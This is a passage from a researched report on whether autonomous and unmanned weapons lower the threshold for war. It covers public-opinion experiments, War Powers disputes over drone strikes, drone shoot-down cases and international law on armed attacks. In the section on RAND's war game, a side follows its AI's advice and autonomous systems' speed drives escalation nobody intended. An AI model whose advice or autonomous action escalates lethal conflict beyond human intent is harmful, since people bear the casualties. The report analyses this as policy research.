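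These pledges put a person in the loop but do not guarantee that the person can judge well. An American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and could have only minutes to decide. Unlike Petrov, the president could order a strike, but might have less reason than he did to doubt the alarm if every briefing relied on the same AI assessment.

The table shows which decisions each policy puts under human control.

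| Policy | To resort to force | To launch an attack | To engage a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023 text) | No rule on who may start a war | Weapons must allow commanders to exercise appropriate judgement | Weapons must allow operators to exercise appropriate judgement |
| US targeting doctrine (2026) | Not its subject | Expects AI to initiate some actions under human monitoring | The same, with complete autonomy as a possibility |
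| Senate committee's draft | Nuclear use only | Requires appropriate judgement in planning attacks | Preserves human responsibility for the use of force |
| Nuclear pledges | Nuclear use only | Nuclear use only | Nuclear use only |

The directive names commanders and operators, who normally have no right to take a country to war, although its phrase "the use of force" could be read to include the first shot of a war. Erskine and Miller expect that, outside the nuclear field, states will resist limits on the decision to go to war, which they regard as their own. A government could still adapt the nuclear promise by itself, pledging that no autonomous weapon will attack another state's territory or forces in peacetime unless someone with constitutional authority approves that particular attack. The pledge would make an exception for intercepting missiles already in flight.

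## Whether people support wars more readily when no soldiers are at risk

Even if a government never lets a machine start a war, it must still decide whether to go to war, and in a democracy that decision depends partly on what voters will accept. *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament considered a crisis after reading different accounts of public opinion. They were more willing to use force when they read that the public favoured it, and they thought defying the public would be politically damaging. Researchers have tested many times whether drones weaken the restraint that public opinion places on governments by keeping soldiers safe, but have hardly ever studied whether autonomous weapons do the same.

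### How losses change support for a war

Casualty sensitivity is the tendency of public support for a war to fall as actual or expected losses among a country's own soldiers rise. The political scientist John Mueller compared opinion polls with casualty figures from the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that in both, support fell steeply after the early losses and more slowly later. As a rough rule, it dropped by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties grew tenfold, so going from 100 casualties to 1,000 reduced support as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. One possible reason is that people who are weakly committed to a war stop supporting it early, while the remaining supporters tolerate much heavier losses.

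Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler agree that casualties reduce support, but they give more weight to whether people expect to win. In their experiments on an imaginary intervention in Yemen, moderately good prospects of success kept support up until casualties became fairly high. In eight rounds of surveys, fewer than 5 per cent of respondents said they measured American progress by the number of American casualties. If most people did, the two explanations would be hard to separate. Adam Berinsky, another political scientist, doubts that most people weigh casualties and the chance of success at all. He thinks they follow the leaders of their own party, and he and James Druckman suggest that people may predict victory because they already support the war.

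These theories imply different effects of robots on public support for war. On Mueller's account, a war without casualties would avoid the long decline in support seen during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. If Gelpi and colleagues are right, robots would do less to sustain support for a war that people expected to lose. If Berinsky is right, the effect of robots would depend largely on whether party leaders agreed about the war.

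Even the standard example of casualty sensitivity is disputed. Walsh and Schulzke cite research by James Burk showing that American support for the intervention in Somalia had fallen before the battle in Mogadishu, which many people believe turned the public against the intervention. They also cite several scholars who think American leaders overestimate the public's fear of casualties. A president who wrongly believes that voters will not tolerate losses will still feel freer to fight with machines, so leaders' beliefs about public opinion could matter as much as public opinion itself.

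Polls from past wars mostly show how people react once soldiers have begun to die. To find out whether weapons that put fewer soldiers at risk make people more willing to start a war, researchers have to ask people about a hypothetical conflict and vary only the weapon.

### Three ways to attack a camp in Yemen

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether risk to soldiers affects support for an attack, using a mock news story about al Qaeda training camps in Yemen, a country few Americans knew much about. In the story, the group had recently tried to bomb an American airliner, and the United States planned to attack the camps. Each respondent read one of three randomly assigned versions. In one, drones would fire missiles and no American personnel would be at risk. In another, crewed aircraft would bomb militants who probably had no weapons that could reach them. In the third, American paratroopers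 would attack on the ground. Respondents rated whether the United States should carry out the attack on a seven-point scale, from definitely not to definitely.

The experiment had two samples, one of 1,000 adults representative of the American population and one of 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many respondents supported the attack whichever version they read, and neither sample showed a reliable difference between drones and crewed aircraft. Both samples supported sending paratroopers less. In the representative sample, after adjustment for party, age and other characteristics, the odds of the fullest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones (odds ratio 0.72).

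Odds compare the number of people who give an answer with the number who don't. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who read about drones gave the attack their fullest support and 60 did not. The odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying this by 0.72 gives 0.48, which corresponds to about 32 people in 100. In this invented example, a 28 per cent fall in the odds is a drop of about eight percentage points.

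The size of the effect is uncertain. Given the margin of error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54, a large effect, to 0.96, almost none. Without the adjustments, the ratio was 0.79, and chance could more easily explain the difference. The effect was somewhat larger and clearer in the Mechanical Turk sample, with ratios of 0.63 and 0.65 depending on the adjustments.

Walsh and Schulzke call the effect modest and think it would matter only when the public was closely divided. More than 70 per cent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, so President Bush did not need drones to win them over. But when opinion is close, the same ratio can change the majority. If 54 per cent of people would support a war fought by drones, only 46 per cent would support it if soldiers fought it.

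Respondents who read about paratroopers expected more American casualties than the others. Estimates of civilian deaths and of the chance of success hardly differed between groups, so concern for soldiers looks like the best explanation of the difference in support. But the story told the drone group that no Americans would be in danger, which may have drawn attention to soldiers' safety.

In another experiment, Walsh and Schulzke avoided mentioning American casualties and asked 1,000 Americans to choose between paired attack plans. The plans varied at random in six respects, including the weapon, the purpose and the chance of success. People again preferred drones to ground troops, but showed no reliable preference for drones over crewed aircraft. Whether a plan used drones or troops affected people's choices about as much as whether it was meant to stop terrorists or to protect oil shipments.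 A high risk of killing civilians and a good chance of success both had larger effects. This fits Gelpi and colleagues' view that people weigh several things at once.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of danger to soldiers. Drones and paratroopers do different jobs. A missile strike is over quickly, while paratroopers may get trapped or need rescuing, so some respondents may have feared a longer war. Crewed aircraft do much the same job as drones, but their pilots were in little danger in the Yemen story. The case of robot infantry requires comparing soldiers and machines doing the same dangerous task, and neither experiment does this.

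### What people infer from the choice of weapon

People can infer something about a conflict from the weapons leaders choose. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that a government may prefer drones where fighting would be especially dangerous for ground forces. Someone who reads about drones may therefore picture a different enemy from someone who reads about paratroopers, and may support the attack for that reason. If so, the earlier experiments may have overstated the effect of keeping soldiers safe.

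McDonald and Walsh ran three experiments that repeated and extended the earlier design, but they led respondents to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or ground troops. The choice of force therefore gave respondents no reason to think that the conflicts differed. Support for military action did not differ between the two groups. Walsh worked on both studies, so this partly corrects his own result.

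The soldiers in the new experiments still faced a danger that drone operators did not. If that danger made people reluctant to fight, some of the difference in support should have remained. But people may accept a risk that nobody could avoid. In the original story, some respondents may have wondered why the government would send paratroopers when it had drones. They would then have been objecting to a needless risk, as Strawser does, and might have supported sending the same paratroopers if drones had never existed. On this interpretation, too, inventing drones would not have made them more willing to fight.

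Research outside the United States gives mixed support to the sceptics. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany and found that the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly affect support for drone strikes compared with traditional operations. But Gleditsch, Tago and Tanaka (2019), in *Spurred by Threats or Afraid of War?*, told Japanese respondents about the likely military and economic costs of a conflict with China over disputed territory, and found that greater awareness of the military costs went with stronger opposition to military action. People may care about losses when told about them, but think little about them when told only which weapon their country will use. The findings may also differ because a long war with China would kill far more people than a raid on a camp.

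### Conscripts and the draft lottery

Experiments on conscription test the same mechanism in reverse, because a draft puts more of the public in danger. In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky asked Americans about possible wars and varied whether the country would fight with volunteers or conscripts. They found that conscription reduced support and concluded that self-interest was the reason.

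McDonald and Walsh's criticism could apply here as well, because a government that introduces a draft presumably expects a big war. Some scholars had predicted that conscription would increase support by showing that a war was important. The Vietnam draft lottery avoids this difficulty because the men in it were all judging the same war. In December 1969 the American government drew birthdays at random to set the order of the draft, and young men with low numbers were much more likely to have to serve. Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker found in *Caught in the Draft* (2011) that these men became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more Democratic than men with high numbers.

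This is good evidence that fear for oneself lowers support for war, as Kant's argument assumes, but replacing a professional army with machines would remove only citizens' concern for other people's lives. The drone experiments suggest that this concern has a smaller effect on support, though it may still be strong in some places. Walsh and Schulzke cite Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen, who find that American communities with unusually heavy losses in past wars are less willing to support new ones. Robots might therefore change support for war most among the families and towns that supply the soldiers.

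### Attacking when something else might work

Kaag and Kreps think that the moral hazard of drones extends from leaders to voters, who may accept an unnecessary war. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story in which the United States would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge from militants. Half of the respondents read that the American defence secretary had found the decision easy because the alternatives were unlikely to work, and the rest read that it was difficult because the alternatives were likely to work.

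Good alternatives cut the odds of stronger support by about 49 per cent among people who read about drones, compared with 37 per cent for crewed aircraft and 55 per cent for ground troops. The effect for drones should have been small if safety made people careless. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones don't appear to create a moral hazard among the public.

Their results rule out the extreme version of the worry, in which people with drones ignore the alternatives altogether, but not a milder version. With only about 380 respondents per weapon, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between drones and ground troops.

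The alternatives were also not peaceful. The fighting had already begun, and the secretary was considering whether to drop weapons to the Iraqi troops or fly in more troops. Respondents who preferred these options wanted someone else to do the fighting, and may not have objected to the battle itself. Because negotiation was not among the alternatives, the experiment did not really test whether people treat war as a last resort. Real governments also rarely announce that the alternatives to an attack are likely to succeed.

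### When foreign civilians may die

Heller expects accurate machines to remove a second restraint, the public's dislike of killing foreign civilians. Johns and Davies ran four experiments in the United States and Britain and found that higher civilian death tolls always reduced support for force, though only moderately. In *Too Brutal for War*, Herzog (2026) varied the expected civilian casualties, effectiveness and weapon type in descriptions of military strikes. Civilian casualties had the strongest effect on American respondents, who also disliked some weapon types regardless of the expected results.

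Walsh and Schulzke tried to separate the effect of accuracy from that of crew safety. In 2013 they told respondents about a planned attack on insurgents in Pakistan and gave the share of people killed in similar attacks who had been civilians. Respondents then rated the plan from 1 (strongly approve) to 4 (strongly disapprove).

| Planned attack | Civilians among those killed in similar attacks | Average rating (lower is more favourable) |
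|---|---|---|
| Accurate missiles from drones | 3 per cent | 2.36 |
| Accurate missiles from crewed aircraft | 3 per cent | 2.32 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 35 per cent | 3.01 |
| Bombs from high altitude | 50 per cent | 3.14 |

Removing the pilot made almost no difference, but the more accurate weapons were much more popular. This supports Heller's prediction, at least for attacks in which the pilots are fairly safe anyway.

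All the respondents then learned that the attack had killed civilians as well as insurgents. Satisfaction with the plan fell by 0.63 points on a five-point scale among those who had read about accurate drones, but hardly changed among those who had expected many civilian deaths. The drone group also wanted to pay the victims' families more. Walsh and Schulzke infer that precise weapons raise people's standards, so they start to see civilian deaths as a failure instead of an accident of war. This disappointment might make the next attack harder to justify, though it arises only after civilians have been killed.

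People also expect a government to use the accuracy it has. In another experiment, about drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen, support fell more when the attackers could not be sure of hitting only combatants than when the insurgents posed no direct threat to the United States. A plain statement that the strikes would violate international law also reduced support. But governments can usually find an expert who thinks their war is legal, and a report that experts were divided had no consistent effect.

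### What people think of machines that choose targets

Polls suggest that most people dislike autonomous weapons. Ipsos's *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 22 per cent of 18,795 respondents supported using such weapons in war. In the United States, 52 per cent were opposed and 24 per cent in favour, while half of Indian respondents were in favour. Human Rights Watch (2019) took the 2018 poll as a sign that the public expected governments to retain human control over force. But people who oppose war in general would also have said they opposed these weapons.

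*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes an experiment in which 999 Americans chose whether a commander in a UN-approved operation against insurgents should send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The researchers varied how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and whether the scenario explicitly made officers responsible for mistakes. Respondents started with a substantial dislike of the autonomous drone, but many changed their preference when it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Stating that officers were responsible made no clear difference, and the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for the victims' dignity mattered.

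In 2026, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues extended this work to the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in *Mind over Metal*. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Chinese respondents were the most supportive. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which suggests that these attitudes may carry over from counterterrorism to larger wars.

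The widest recent survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from support for non-lethal decisions to machines that kill without human control. Autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. People who thought AI was beneficial in general supported its military uses more, as did people with hawkish views on foreign policy. Surprisingly, so did those who saw greater risks in AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military AI as strategically necessary.

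These surveys measure whether people approve of a weapon or a use of AI, not whether they support starting a war. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* the operation was already under way and neither drone had a pilot on board, so the answers can't be used to measure the effect of keeping soldiers safe. They do show why findings about drones may not apply to autonomous weapons. People might be more willing to support a war fought by a robot army because no soldiers on their side would die, but less willing because they don't want machines to decide whom to kill. If the machines proved more accurate than soldiers, much of that reluctance might disappear.

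RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, comes closest to the missing evidence. It found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention in an imaginary scenario, and that moral arguments had the most influence. This is one scenario in a country where people have reason to be careful when answering questions about war, and where voters have little power to restrain the government. The dissertation also used a model of a confrontation between major powers to argue that autonomous weapons could still make war somewhat more likely, for example by lowering its economic costs.

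Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes another experiment, which varies whether a human operator or a machine has the authority to decide on a drone strike. The participants are Americans and Israelis, and he did not yet have results.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What respondents judged |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Schulzke, Yemen story | Drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops | Whether to launch a new attack |
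| McDonald and Walsh | Drones or ground troops, with the weather as the reason | Whether to take military action |
| RAND | Robotic technology, among other things | Whether to intervene in another country |
| *Algorithmic Aversion?* | Risk of error and responsibility | Which of two drones to use |
| Rosendorf and colleagues | Risk of error and type of enemy | Whether to use autonomous weapons |
| Jungherr and colleagues | Nothing at random, but six uses of AI | Whether each use is acceptable |

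### An experiment on starting a war with robots

A better experiment would ask people whether their country should go to war, with continued negotiation as an alternative. Each respondent would read one of three versions of a scenario in which their government is considering a ground invasion to take a disputed province. The invading force would be soldiers, remote-controlled robots or autonomous robots. The length of the war, the chance of success and the expected civilian deaths would be the same in each version. Comparing soldiers with remote-controlled robots would show the effect of sparing soldiers, while comparing the two kinds of robot would show the effect of letting machines choose targets.

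The story would also need to give a reason for the choice of force that doesn't suggest how dangerous the enemy is, as McDonald and Walsh's did. For instance, a fault in a transport fleet might leave only one kind of unit available. The researchers could then ask respondents how dangerous they thought the enemy was, to check that the three groups had imagined the same war.

The invasion should have a just cause in some versions of the scenario, such as freeing an ally's territory, and an unjust one in others, such as seizing a gas field. Critics of robot armies would have much more reason to worry if machines increased support for the gas-field war than if they increased support only for the liberation. Varying whether the talks were going well would test whether voters still treat war as a last resort.

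All this would take a large sample. If opinion is roughly even, detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups with 80 per cent reliability takes about 1,570 people in each group, or 4,700 for the three kinds of force. Testing whether the effect of robots is five points larger for an unjust war than for a just one would take about 12,500 people, even with only two kinds of force. Walsh and Schulzke had about 330 people for each weapon in their representative sample, enough to reliably detect a gap of about eleven points on a yes-or-no question. Their seven-point scale made smaller effects somewhat easier to detect, but they could still have missed one large enough to swing a close vote.

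The researchers should also give the same people later news of the imaginary war. After a year, one group might read that 2,000 soldiers had died and another that the enemy had destroyed 2,000 robots. The existing experiments mostly measure support before the fighting starts, when Mueller would expect it to be high anyway. If he is right, robots would have a larger effect on support later in the war, because there would be no deaths among the country's own soldiers to turn voters against it.

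## How governments have acted when only machines were at risk

No government has fought a war with robots alone, but several have had to decide what the law required of them, or how forcefully to retaliate, when an enemy could harm only their machines. Nearly all of these decisions concerned remotely piloted aircraft, with a person choosing the targets, and in Libya many of the aircraft had crews. They are still the closest available record of how leaders behave when their own people are not in danger.

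### The sixty-day rule

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often fought without seeking its approval. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto to prevent another Vietnam. A president who sends armed forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where they are clearly imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must stop using those forces 60 days after submitting the report, or 60 days after it was due if that is earlier, unless Congress has authorised the fighting. The law allows up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

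Congress left "hostilities" undefined. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration's Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* quotes a House committee report from the time, according to which the drafters preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was somewhat broader. They meant it to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, government lawyers defined it more narrowly, requiring that American units be actively exchanging fire with enemy units.

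The narrower definition of hostilities requires an exchange of fire, which requires an enemy who can shoot back. So, oddly, the better a weapon protects its users, the less likely its use is to count as hostilities.

### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the United States joined a campaign, authorised by the UN Security Council, to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. It handed command to NATO on 4 April, but American aircraft kept refuelling allied planes and attacking air defences, and Predator drones struck selected targets. Congress had not voted to authorise these operations by the sixtieth day, 20 May.

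Harold Koh (2011), the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee in *Libya and War Powers* that the Libya operation did not amount to the kind of hostilities covered by the War Powers Resolution's deadline. He gave four reasons: American forces had a limited, supporting mission; they faced little danger, with no ground troops, no casualties and no real exchanges of fire; the conflict was unlikely to escalate; and the United States was using limited means. Koh said the conclusion might have been different if any of the four had been missing.

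Koh also argued from the law's purpose, saying that the Congress of 1973 worried mainly about the safety of American troops and about getting trapped in a war it could not end. This argument has some merit, since a government can withdraw drones whenever it likes and has no besieged troops to rescue. But the precedents he cited suggest that presidents can avoid the deadline even when troops are at risk. Earlier administrations had found no hostilities in Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, where American soldiers died.

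The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected Koh's reading and approved a text stating that the operations in Libya, expressly including strikes by unmanned aircraft, were hostilities. According to Just Security, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally advises presidents on such questions, had also disagreed with the White House.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee, Koh (2011) accepted that American forces were in an armed conflict in Libya under international law. That is hard to reconcile with the House committee's view that "hostilities" is the broader term. A defender of his position could say that the two laws serve different purposes, and that rules protecting civilians should apply more readily than a rule about withdrawing troops. NATO's operation ended in October, more than seven months after the first strikes, and Congress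 never authorised the American part in it.

### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025 the United States began striking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, killing people it said were smuggling drugs. By 2 November it had announced 15 strikes and 65 deaths. President Trump reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the sixty days ended on 3 November.

The head of the Office of Legal Counsel told a group of lawmakers that the deadline did not apply. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* quotes a senior official's explanation that even at its broadest, the law covers only "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones launched from naval vessels were carrying out most of the strikes, and the vessels were too far away for anyone on the targeted boats to endanger Americans.

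Just Security's critique points out that presidents of both parties had reported attacks from a safe distance as hostilities, including missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and on Syria in 2017 and 2018. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because the attacks ended before anyone had to decide whether the sixty-day limit applied. The history of the War Powers Resolution is stronger evidence against the administration's position. Anger at Nixon's bombing of Cambodia helped get the resolution through Congress, so it would be strange if it did not cover bombing.

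Another objection, made in Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'*, is that if the boats could not hurt anyone, they posed no immediate threat, and the United States had no justification for killing the people on board. The administration would presumably answer that the threat was to Americans who might take the drugs, not to the navy. But it had also claimed that the country had suffered an "armed attack" and was in an armed conflict with the smugglers, which makes Koh's difficulty more serious for the administration.

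The government has refused to publish the Justice Department opinion that gives its full legal reasoning for the strikes, though members of Congress could read it in mid-November 2025, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

Judging by what officials have said, the boat argument relies on only one of Koh's four facts, the safety of American forces. The difference would matter greatly if machines invaded and occupied a country while their operators stayed at home. Under Koh's reasoning, this would count as hostilities because of the operation's size and the risk of escalation. Under the reasoning reported in 2025, a president could continue the occupation for years without asking Congress.

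Courts would be unlikely to enforce the sixty-day limit on a war fought only by machines. Judges have repeatedly declined to rule on whether presidents have broken the limit. In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, the lawyer Scott Anderson (2026) thinks service members sent into the fighting are best placed to sue, because they can show that an unlawful war harms them personally. If only machines were sent, few people could show such harm.

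### The deadline in the Iran war

The war with Iran in 2026 put Americans in danger, and it also went past the deadline. It began on 28 February and Trump reported it on 2 March, so the sixty days ended on 1 May. That day he wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on 7 April and that the hostilities had therefore "terminated". The day before, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had given senators a slightly different argument, that a ceasefire pauses the sixty-day count. Rimmer (2026, *Trump is supposed to get Congress' approval*) reports that the Republican senator Thom Tillis questioned this argument.

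Anderson thinks the letter stretched an old argument. Earlier presidents had treated separate rounds of fighting as separate hostilities, each with its own sixty days, but they could usually present the rounds as unconnected. This time the navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and on 19 April it had fired on a ship to disable its engine. On 4 May the United States began an operation involving 15,000 service members to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iranian forces reportedly attacked them more than ten times in two days. On 7 May American aircraft struck an Iranian port and a coastal city. An official told Axios that the strikes did not restart the war.

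Anderson notes that the administration could have borrowed the argument about Libya instead, but the campaign was too big for it to fit.

After more than half a dozen failed attempts, the House voted on 3 June to end the hostilities, and the Senate followed on 23 June. Both chambers had passed similar measures on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020, which Trump vetoed, although Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, calls the 2026 votes the first time since the 1973 law that both had approved directing a president to remove forces from hostilities. The 2026 resolution lacked the force of law, according to a New York Times report quoted by Outside the Beltway. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, most lawyers have thought that Congress can force a president to withdraw forces only through a measure the president can veto.

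Risk to Americans is only one possible reason that Congress resisted the Iran war after a Senate attempt to stop the boat strikes had failed the previous autumn. The Iran war was also vastly larger and had caused an energy crisis. And the Yemen measure passed both chambers even though American forces were mostly helping Saudi Arabia from a distance.

Of the two legal arguments, the claim that nobody on the American side is in danger can last longer, because a president can keep making it while American forces are firing. The claim that the fighting has stopped becomes hard to defend as soon as anyone fires.

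### The drone that Iran shot down

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unmanned surveillance aircraft worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the aircraft was in international airspace, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. Trump approved strikes on three sites in response. By his own account, he asked how many people would die, was told about 150, and called off the attack ten minutes before it was due because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". The United States carried out a cyber attack instead.

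Trump also told reporters that it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been on board. The World (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, its loss did not start a wider war. Trump's words support that, but he had first responded to the loss of a machine by approving an attack that might have killed 150 people, and he changed his mind very late.

Six months later, in December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran and killed about 25 of its members in air strikes. Days later, after a crowd had attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, a US drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. President Trump reacted far more violently to one death than to the loss of a very expensive aircraft, but the comparison is rough because by then he was also responding to months of other incidents.

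*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) begins with two cases that make a clearer comparison. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But states have not always retaliated when their crewed aircraft were shot down, either.

| Loss | Deaths on board | Response |
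|---|---|---|
| American U-2 over Cuba, 1962 | 1 | President Kennedy held back from striking the missile sites |
| American reconnaissance plane off North Korea, 1969 | 31 | A large mobilisation, but no strike |
| Russian drone over Turkey, October 2015 | None | None in public |
| Russian jet near the Turkish border, November 2015 | 1 | Air strikes on Turkish-backed forces in Syria |
| American Global Hawk near Iran, 2019 | None | A strike called off, then a cyber attack |

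Kennedy and Nixon both had good reasons to fear the consequences of a strike. Judging from the table, it seems that crew deaths put pressure on leaders to retaliate, but that they can resist it when the other side is dangerous enough.

### War games with and without a pilot

Real cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew on board, so Lin-Greenberg ran war games. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise a commander on a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan (an American ally) and neighbouring Katunia. In the scenario, a Katunian missile had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

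None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. They also joked a good deal, with one army officer asking, "Where do you bury the survivors?" All three of the other teams recommended a strike, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but a split this complete is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike whatever they had read. There are 35 ways to choose which three teams read about the crewed plane, and only one of them selects exactly those three. The probability of that is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

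Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, varying what had happened to the pilot of a crewed aircraft. They favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. Officers therefore seem to treat an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself, whether or not anyone dies.

Three of the four drone teams worried that a weak response would damage America's reputation or invite more attacks. The game stopped before Katunia could reply, and the players were planners, who don't have to face voters or a pilot's family. Still, Trump's decision in 2019 was much like the drone teams'.

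This restraint can also encourage rivals to shoot down drones. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders may be readier to do so when they expect little retaliation. Two researchers at the Dutch peace organisation PAX had made the same point in a 2018 study described by ExecutiveGov. The threshold for using force therefore falls on both sides, because one state is more willing to send a drone and the other is more willing to destroy it.

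### RAND's game with autonomous systems

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, published by RAND in 2020, describes a war game that bears more directly on autonomous weapons. The players played through a future crisis in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies such as Japan had all deployed many autonomous systems.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, gives a move-by-move account of the wargame. Japan and the United States held exercises around disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China watched at first, then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When that failed, China tried to stop Japanese ships from leaving port and sank an unmanned cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down some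 of the unmanned ones.

Nobody had died up to this point. Japan and the United States then decided they had put up with enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew.

The attacks on machines had seemed low-risk to China, but they led step by step to an attack on people. Lin-Greenberg thinks repeated drone losses could similarly lead a state to stop holding back, though his own game tested only the first loss.

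RAND distinguished between who makes the decisions and who is physically in danger. Escalation is least likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can pause and the loss of a machine is easier to accept. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in danger. In RAND's wargame, the Americans and Japanese were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. But the more cautious side also lost the initiative, which gives a government under pressure a reason to let its machines decide more.

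RAND's players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. This may address the problem Gartzke raises, that sending robots shows little commitment. A government that sets its weapons to fire by themselves makes its threat harder to withdraw, but only by giving up the chance to reconsider. In RAND's game, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended.

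All of this comes from one game with no comparison group. The same players might have blundered into the same battle with crewed ships.

### Whether destroying a machine is an armed attack

If the loss of a drone counts as an armed attack under Article 51 of the UN Charter, the state that owned it may respond with necessary and proportionate force. If it doesn't, the state can protest, demand compensation or impose sanctions, but on the usual view it may not use force.

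The International Court of Justice set the main test for an armed attack in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. It distinguished the gravest uses of force, which are armed attacks, from lesser ones, such as a "mere frontier incident", by their "scale and effects". The United States has never accepted this distinction. It holds that any unlawful use of force can give rise to a right of self-defence, limited by necessity and proportionality.

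Under the International Court of Justice's test, deaths don't determine whether an incident is an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the court did not exclude the possibility that mining a single warship could be an armed attack, although the mine in question had killed nobody. In 2005, a tribunal dealing with the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when soldiers died.

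The best argument for treating an attack on an unmanned aircraft as an attack on the state is that the aircraft belongs to the state's armed forces. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes an attack on another state's "land, sea or air forces" and does not require anyone to be aboard. If such attacks did not count, a country could lose its whole robot fleet without gaining the right to defend it, and an enemy that knew this would destroy the fleet first.

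The opposing argument is that the harm may be too small to justify a military response. If a border patrol shoots down a small quadcopter, the owner loses equipment worth a few thousand dollars, and it would be absurd for that loss to create a right to bomb the patrol's barracks. The same definition of aggression allows the Security Council to disregard acts that are not grave enough.

A sensible application of the scale and effects test would treat the absence of a crew as one fact among several. The loss of the quadcopter would not count as an armed attack. The loss of a Global Hawk in international airspace is a harder case, and the loss of fifty armed drones guarding a frontier would probably qualify, especially if it left the country open to invasion. Some lawyers would also add up a series of smaller attacks, a possibility the court has left open. On that view, the attacks on the unmanned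 cargo ship and the submarine hunters in RAND's game might together amount to an armed attack, even though none did alone.

The machine's location also matters, because a military aircraft needs permission to enter another state's airspace. If Iran was right about the Global Hawk's position, it had a much better case for shooting it down.

State practice on this is limited, but the United States has treated Iran's shooting down of an unmanned American aircraft as an armed attack. It did so in a January 2020 letter to the Security Council justifying the killing of Soleimani, six months after Trump had judged a deadly response disproportionate. The two positions are compatible, because an armed attack permits only a proportionate response. The American position as a whole is harder to accept. The United States treated the loss of one drone as grave enough to help justify killing a general,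 yet claimed that a campaign that killed 65 people, with drones carrying out most of the strikes, did not amount to "hostilities". The first claim concerns international law and the second American law, but both gave the president more freedom to use force.

### A strike that nobody intended

An autonomous weapon could also strike another country because of a fault. The state that owns it would normally be responsible and owe compensation, but the strike wouldn't necessarily count as an armed attack.

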